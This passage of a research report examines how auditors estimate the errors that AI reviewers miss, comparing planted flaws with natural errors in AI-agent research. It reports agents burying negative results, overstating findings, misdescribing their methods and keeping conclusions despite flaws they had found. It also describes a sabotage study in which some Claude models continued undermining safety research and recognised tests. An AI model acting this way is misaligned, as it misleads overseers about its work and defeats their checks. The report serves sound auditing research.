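Recall here is the share of all errors that fall in the part selected for review. The formula comes from dividing the number of remaining errors by the number of unreviewed items.

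Gulati and Wunder applied it to language models' answers to mathematics problems. They compared two ways of choosing which answers to review. One used the model's own judgement of whether its answer was correct. The other used a probe, a small classifier they trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity.

Google's Gemma 3 12B got 6.1% of its answers wrong on a set of school mathematics problems, and reviewers could check 5% of the answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 61 would be wrong and 50 would be reviewed. The answers selected using the probe included 48.7% of the errors, or about 30, leaving 31 errors among the 950 unreviewed answers, a rate of 3.3%. Those selected using the model's own judgement included only 26.3% of the errors, leaving 45 and a rate of 4.7%. The error rate among unreviewed answers was therefore 1.44 percentage points lower with the probe than with the model's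 own judgement.

The formula is exact only when it uses the recall for natural flaws. Using the catch rate for planted flaws instead can give a very misleading answer. Suppose 60 of 1,000 research claims contain natural flaws, and a system selects 100 of the claims for review. If the system selects 75% of the planted flaws in an audit, the auditor would expect 15 natural flaws among the 900 unreviewed claims, a rate of 1.7%. But if the system selects only 30% of the natural flaws, the unreviewed claims contain 42, a rate of 4.7%.

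The formula also needs the overall error rate, which is usually unknown in fuzzy research. The auditor could estimate it from the natural flaws found in the reviewed part. If reviewers confirm 12 flaws there and recall is 75%, the estimated total is 16, which leaves 4 in the unreviewed part. But this is Mills's estimate again, and it is wrong for the same reason if planted flaws are easier to select than natural ones.

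Gulati and Wunder's results illustrate why recall measured on one kind of material may not hold for another. When they trained the probe on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another, it was worse at separating right from wrong answers in all six comparisons, and the model's own judgement did better than the probe in five of them. The numerical precision of the models and the permitted length of their answers also changed between the two sets, so the type of problem may not explain the whole decline. Gulati and Wunder advise rechecking the probe on labelled answers from the setting where people will use it.

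They could measure recall for natural errors because every problem had a known answer. For fuzzy research, an auditor could estimate the flaw rate without seeds or a recall figure by asking experts to examine a random sample of the unreviewed claims. If the experts found flaws in 4 of 100 claims, the rate of flaws they can recognise would plausibly be between about 2% and 10%. The estimate would still leave out any flaw that the experts share with the agents, such as an assumption that the whole field accepts.

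## How closely do planted flaws resemble the errors AI research really contains?

Mills's formula assumes that reviewers find natural flaws as readily as planted ones, and people who build seeded-flaw tests rarely claim to have shown this. Litvak says it is unknown how the 100 errors planted in psychology papers compare with those in real papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* warns that its error types may not reflect natural ones. Judging the assumption requires knowing what natural flaws look like, and three studies from 2026 looked for them in the work of research agents.

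### Errors that agents make by themselves

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks based on published science. The agents received the background and the unresolved question but not the published result. They carried out the whole project, from the literature search to a review of their own report. Eight combinations of a language model and agent software each attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs.

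Experts read complete runs, noted what had gone wrong, and sorted the problems into 45 patterns. A judge agent then examined the code, logs, data and report from every run, and found an average of about 16 patterns in each. These are some of the most common:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Identified a critical flaw in its own work but kept the conclusion | 82.5% |
| Reported success while burying negative results | 78.1% |
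| Drew a conclusion that its method did not support | 77.5% |
| Described a method that its code did not implement | 72.1% |
| Tested its result in a circular way or took a shortcut | 69.0% |
| Measured something easier than what the task asked for | 68.1% |
| Left out critical limitations | 62.2% |

In one run, an agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network's predictions were barely better than always guessing the average. The agent noticed this and called the headline result "uninterpretable" in its review section, but then opened the abstract with it anyway.

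The judge agent agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75). The experts had also marked about 85% of the patterns it reported, and it found 81% of the patterns they marked. The 82.5% in the first row is less certain than these figures suggest, because Fei and colleagues are less confident about the group of patterns it belongs to and don't report agreement for each pattern. The experts had also used the same 50 runs to refine the categories. An automatic checker sent back any analysis that lacked depth, which may have encouraged the judge to find fault with every stage of a project.

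In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) looked for "research integrity violations", meaning anything that makes research look more successful than it was. Their detector uses two agents running on models from different companies. One reads the full record of a run and proposes violations, and the other checks each proposal and searches for violations the first missed.

The 300 runs checked had an average of 17.6 violations each when agents had to complete a whole research project, but only 6 or 7 on tasks with a score to optimise. Two kinds of violation made up 57.6% of all findings: misdescribing work that the agent had done, and overstating a result or the agent's contribution to it. For example, one agent repeated its selection of image classifiers on 40 random resamples of the data to see whether it would keep choosing the same ones. It reported that the chosen group appeared in over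 90% of the resamples, but only one classifier did. Two others appeared in 62.5% and 55%, and the agent had added a fourth later without repeating the test.

At least one citation-related violation appeared in 76.1% of the runs that covered a whole project. This category includes wrong authors or years for real papers and real sources cited for something they don't say, so the figure is not the share of runs that invented a study.

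To test the detector, 17 AI researchers annotated 60 other runs. Of the detector's findings, 87.1% matched one of theirs, and it found 83.3% of the violations they had marked. If those rates also hold for the larger set, its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and the average of 17.6 becomes 17.6 × 0.871/0.833, or about 18.4. The average depends more on what counts as a violation. The detector was instructed not to dismiss a problem for being minor, so the 17.6 violations can include some that would not justify rejecting a paper. All the complete research projects in the test came from a single combination of model and software, which was not one of the six used for the 300 runs, so the detector's accuracy on complete projects by those six is less certain.

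*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traces errors in the reports of three open-source research systems to the agent that introduced them. The method starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and checks whether the agent that wrote the sentence had evidence for it in its inputs. If that agent made no mistake, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the evidence, and so on.

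In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the method attributed 84.7% of errors to the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others and assembles the report. The figures for the other two systems were 52.6% and 100%. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were claims unsupported by what the agent had read. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a missing source, and the sentences containing them may well be true.

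This detector is the least reliable of the three. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. Its choice of supporting passages, which determines where it looks next, matched theirs for 75% of the relevant sentences. The search also works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the search attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% may therefore overstate the share of errors that begin in the orchestrator.

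### What auditors usually plant

Most of the planted flaws described so far were changed numbers, reversed findings, overstated claims or faulty citations. Alharbi, for example, changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim that the new method consistently beats them all. Only some of these flaws closely resemble the errors agents make on their own.

| Natural error | Closest planted flaw | Main difference |
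|---|---|---|
| The report misdescribes what the agents did | A claim altered to contradict the code or logs (Queen and colleagues) | Small, if the reviewer has the records |
| A source doesn't support the sentence citing it | An altered citation (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*) | Small |
| The conclusion is overstated | A strengthened claim (Alharbi) | The seed contradicts the results, but a natural overstatement may only go beyond them |
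| The report omits a limitation or bad result | Deleted information (Litvak) | Auditors rarely plant omissions, but agents make them in most runs |
| The experiment could not have failed | A sabotaged experiment (Shenoy and colleagues) | Ordinary edits to a paper leave the experiment unchanged |
| The agent ignores a flaw it has found | None | The failure lies in what the agent does next |

Where a flaw is planted also affects how closely it resembles a real error. In the tutoring example, the auditor reversed a finding in the summary of a single study. Real systems seem to make few mistakes there, although it is a convenient place to plant a flaw. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* reports that the components that extracted or summarised text from one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the cases sampled, compared with 62.0% when AI-Q summarised all the documents returned by a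 search. A more typical error in the tutoring workflow would be a false statement about what several studies show together.

Planted contradictions are still a fair test of one large group of natural errors. Fei and colleagues conclude that the evidence of most failures is already in the agent's files, but nobody compares it with the report. A reviewer that reliably made this comparison would probably catch many natural errors as well as planted ones like those of Queen and colleagues.

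### Why natural flaws may be harder to find

An agent usually checks its work before handing it over, so the errors that remain are ones its check missed. Suppose an agent makes 70 easy errors and 30 hard ones, and its check removes 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. That leaves 14 easy errors and 24 hard ones, which raises the share of hard errors from 30% to 63%. If an auditor then plants flaws in the finished report with the original mix of easy and hard, reviewers will find them much more easily than the natural errors. The auditor can reduce this problem by planting the flaws before the agent's check and measuring how many of the surviving ones later reviewers catch.

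But this argument assumes that agents fix the errors they find. In most of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the judge found that the agent had described a critical flaw but left the conclusion unchanged. An error can therefore remain even when it is easy to find. Fang and colleagues saw similar behavior with planted errors, which their reviewer sometimes recorded in its log but left out of the review.

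Training might also make natural flaws harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents trained for human approval will keep the kinds of error that human judges overlook, whereas the flaws an auditor plants aren't selected this way. The evidence is only indirect. In the study by Fei and colleagues, invented results appeared in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 but in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max, while unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. This pattern would fit if training had removed the most conspicuous errors and left the others. But more capable models may also have less need to invent results, and the study didn't compare models before and after training for approval. Either way, an auditor who plants an invented result in a strong agent's work is testing for an error that such agents rarely make.

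An auditor cannot reproduce some natural errors by editing one passage. In the building example, the code, logs, tables and abstract could all consistently show that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The mistake was treating an untrained network as a serious competitor. To plant this flaw, an auditor would have to break the network before the experiment and let the agents write up the results. A narrow way of thinking is even harder to plant. Fei and colleagues point out that when an agent never considers a second hypothesis, its records contain nothing about that hypothesis for a checker to find.

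Errors in combining evidence pose a similar problem. An auditor can plant a sentence claiming that the ten honesty evaluations are independent, but an agent that makes this mistake on its own may just multiply the probabilities without ever stating the assumption.

### Clues that a flaw was planted

Planted flaws can also be easier to find for reasons unrelated to the error. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a language model insert 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 conference papers, then asked people to read a sample of 50. The readers judged that 34% didn't follow coherently from one sentence to the next and that 8% sounded obviously AI-written. The incoherence matters more for AI research, because a reviewer may object to an awkward passage without understanding what is wrong with it. Sounding AI-written matters less, since a model writes the whole report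 anyway.

An auditor could measure this effect by having the same model rewrite passages without changing their meaning. If reviewers flag many of these rewrites, they are probably catching some of the planted flaws because of the writing. Teo and colleagues mention that a reviewer with web access could also take a shortcut by finding the original paper and comparing the two versions. A reviewer could do the same with old drafts if the workflow keeps them.

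Agents may even recognise that they are being tested. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Kirk, Souly and colleagues placed four Claude models in simulated research work at an AI company. They measured "evaluation awareness", how far a model recognises that it is being tested, and found it notably high in Claude Opus 4.7 Preview, even though nobody had prompted the model to consider the possibility.

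In one part of the study, the models took over runs in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine safety research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. Opus 4.7 Preview, which had the best result, often suspected a test, and Kirk and colleagues list this awareness among the study's limitations. The study measured sabotage, so it doesn't show that awareness raises the catch rate for planted flaws. But an agent that suspects a test may well check its sources more carefully than usual. The *BMJ* researchers kept one group of reviewers unaware of their experiment for the same reason.

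Kirk and colleagues also measured whether four models could recognise that they had not produced the earlier part of a run themselves, and all four did this poorly. An agent may therefore be unlikely to notice that an auditor has planted a flaw in its earlier notes. Auditors would have to check this again as models change, for instance by searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests or tampering.

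### Seeds that are harder than natural flaws

Planted flaws can also be harder to catch than natural ones. Xi and colleagues kept only flaws that a fresh copy of the model had missed. Natural flaws are filtered this strictly only if the agents' own checks are equally good and the agents act on the results. GPT-5's 39% detection rate on the planted flaws may therefore underestimate how often it would find a typical natural flaw.

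Many natural errors are neither subtle nor important. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen, published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the mistakes, more than four per paper. They considered 86 of these to be more substantive, so about two-thirds were fairly minor.

The same checker caught 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. This catch rate isn't comparable to the 83% reported for natural mistakes, which is the share of the checker's objections that were correct. Its catch rate for natural mistakes can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many it missed in those 60 papers.

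### Tests on real errors

Comparing planted flaws directly with natural errors requires natural errors whose location is known. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 91 such errors from 83 papers for a benchmark called SPOT. They searched PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research, and a collection of withdrawn papers. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone. Of the 91 errors, 59 had led to published corrections and 32 to retractions.

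OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models Son and colleagues tested in 2025, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error, but this figure may understate its accuracy, because they counted every other objection as false. If published papers typically contain several minor mistakes, as *To Err Is Human* suggests, some of those objections were probably right.

Results from Gemini 2.5 Pro allow a rough comparison between planted and natural errors. The model found 19.8% of the planted errors in FLAWS, the benchmark built by Xi and colleagues, and a preview version found 10.1% of the natural errors in SPOT. Part of the gap comes from 27 duplicated images in SPOT, none of which the preview version found. Excluding them raises its rate to about 14%. Differences in scoring could easily account for the rest, because FLAWS gave credit for pointing to the right text, while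 SPOT also required a correct description of the error.

Teo and colleagues tested review systems on planted contradictions and on real mistakes in withdrawn papers, and report that the systems did worse on the real mistakes. This is the most direct evidence that planted flaws can be too easy to find. But the two sets contain different papers and different kinds of mistake, so the comparison doesn't show whether a natural flaw is harder to find than a planted one of the same kind.

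Newer systems do much better on part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) selected 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) when asked once. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and has separate agents examine each one, found 26 (89.7%).

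Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1%, but they acknowledge that their grader was more lenient. The 21.1% also covers every type of error in SPOT. On equations and proofs alone, o3 found 62.6% of the errors at least once in four attempts. Newer models may also have read about the retractions during training, since the papers date from 2024 or later. The improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how large it is from these figures.

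Like planted flaws, SPOT includes few errors of judgement. Only two of its 91 errors concern the set-up of an experiment, compared with 37 in equations and proofs. Son and colleagues avoided questions that researchers had not settled, and authors are more likely to admit a broken proof than a doubtful interpretation. SPOT also contains only errors that somebody found, so a model may do well on it and still miss the errors of judgement that people have missed.

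Software engineers have tested more thoroughly whether artificial faults can stand in for real ones. In 2014 René Just and colleagues compared 357 real faults in five open-source programs with artificial faults made by small automatic changes to the code. For 73% of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also exposed artificial faults that the other tests had missed. Test suites that caught more artificial faults also tended to catch more real ones. But about 17% of the real faults, including some that programmers could fix only by changing the algorithm, had no artificial counterpart.

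This result supports using planted faults to compare software tests. It supports planting flaws in research less strongly, because the engineers could run a program to see whether a test exposed a fault. The real faults with no planted counterpart are also the ones that most resemble a badly designed experiment, where the mistake didn't come from a small edit.

### How auditors can allow for the difference

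An auditor can choose seeds to match natural errors. The catalogues by Fei and colleagues and Siow and colleagues show which kinds are common, so an audit could include many more omitted limitations and misdescribed procedures, and fewer invented results. Reusing real mistakes would be even better. If an agent described an experiment it never ran and someone later corrected the report, the auditor can restore the original error and give that version to a new reviewer. These seeds have no artificial wording, and the corrected report serves as the clean copy, but they represent only the natural errors that someone caught.

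The auditor can also plant flaws at several levels of difficulty and report each level separately. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) did this with citations in legal documents. Models caught nearly all the easy errors, which cited the wrong case. The hard errors cited the right case but the wrong passage, and models caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of these in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in lawyers' briefs. A combined average would mostly reflect how many easy and hard errors the experimenters had planted.

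Teo and colleagues graded their contradictions by importance. They had a model map how each paper's statements support one another, then counted the steps from the altered statement to one of the main claims. Reviewers caught a smaller share of the contradictions that were further from a main claim. A catch rate based on main claims would therefore overstate how often reviewers catch mistakes in the details, some of which may matter. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* also grades its errors by severity, but cautions that the levels are not comparable between types of error, so a "subtle" citation error may be much harder to find than a "subtle" mistake in a formula.

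The strongest defence of planted errors is that they let an auditor compare workflows without estimating the number of natural errors. The planted errors may all be too easy to catch, but if adding a second reviewer raises their catch rate from 50% to 70%, it probably helps with natural errors too. This comparison assumes only that the workflow that catches more planted errors also catches more natural ones, whereas Mills's formula assumes that the catch rates for planted and natural errors are equal.

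Even this weaker assumption can fail if the workflows are good at catching different kinds of flaws. In the following invented example, 80% of the planted flaws are contradictions and 20% are omissions, while 60% of the natural flaws are omissions.

| | Workflow A | Workflow B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions caught | 90% | 70% |
| Omissions caught | 10% | 40% |
| Planted flaws caught | 74% | 64% |
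| Natural flaws caught | 42% | 52% |

The audit ranks A first, although B catches more natural flaws. If the auditor publishes separate catch rates for contradictions and omissions, readers can apply whatever mix they think is realistic. A workflow that does better on both ranks first under any mix.

The measured benefit of a review system can depend on which kinds of errors are planted. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compared the review system OpenAIReview with a plain request to a language model, using the same planted errors. OpenAIReview caught 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. The two caught similar shares of the errors in mathematical symbols (47.3% and 45.8%), so an audit that planted only these errors would have found hardly any benefit.

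A detector of natural errors could test whether such comparisons carry over to natural errors. Siow and colleagues had an agent monitor ongoing research and warn the researcher agent about violations. Across 60 pairs of runs, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. If an auditor planted flaws in the same workflow and the monitor also raised the catch rate for those, testing with planted flaws would have identified a change that also reduces natural errors. The count of natural errors would need an independent check, because the monitor and the detector that counted the remaining violations used the same language model and the same list of questions. An error that neither could recognise would not have appeared in either average.
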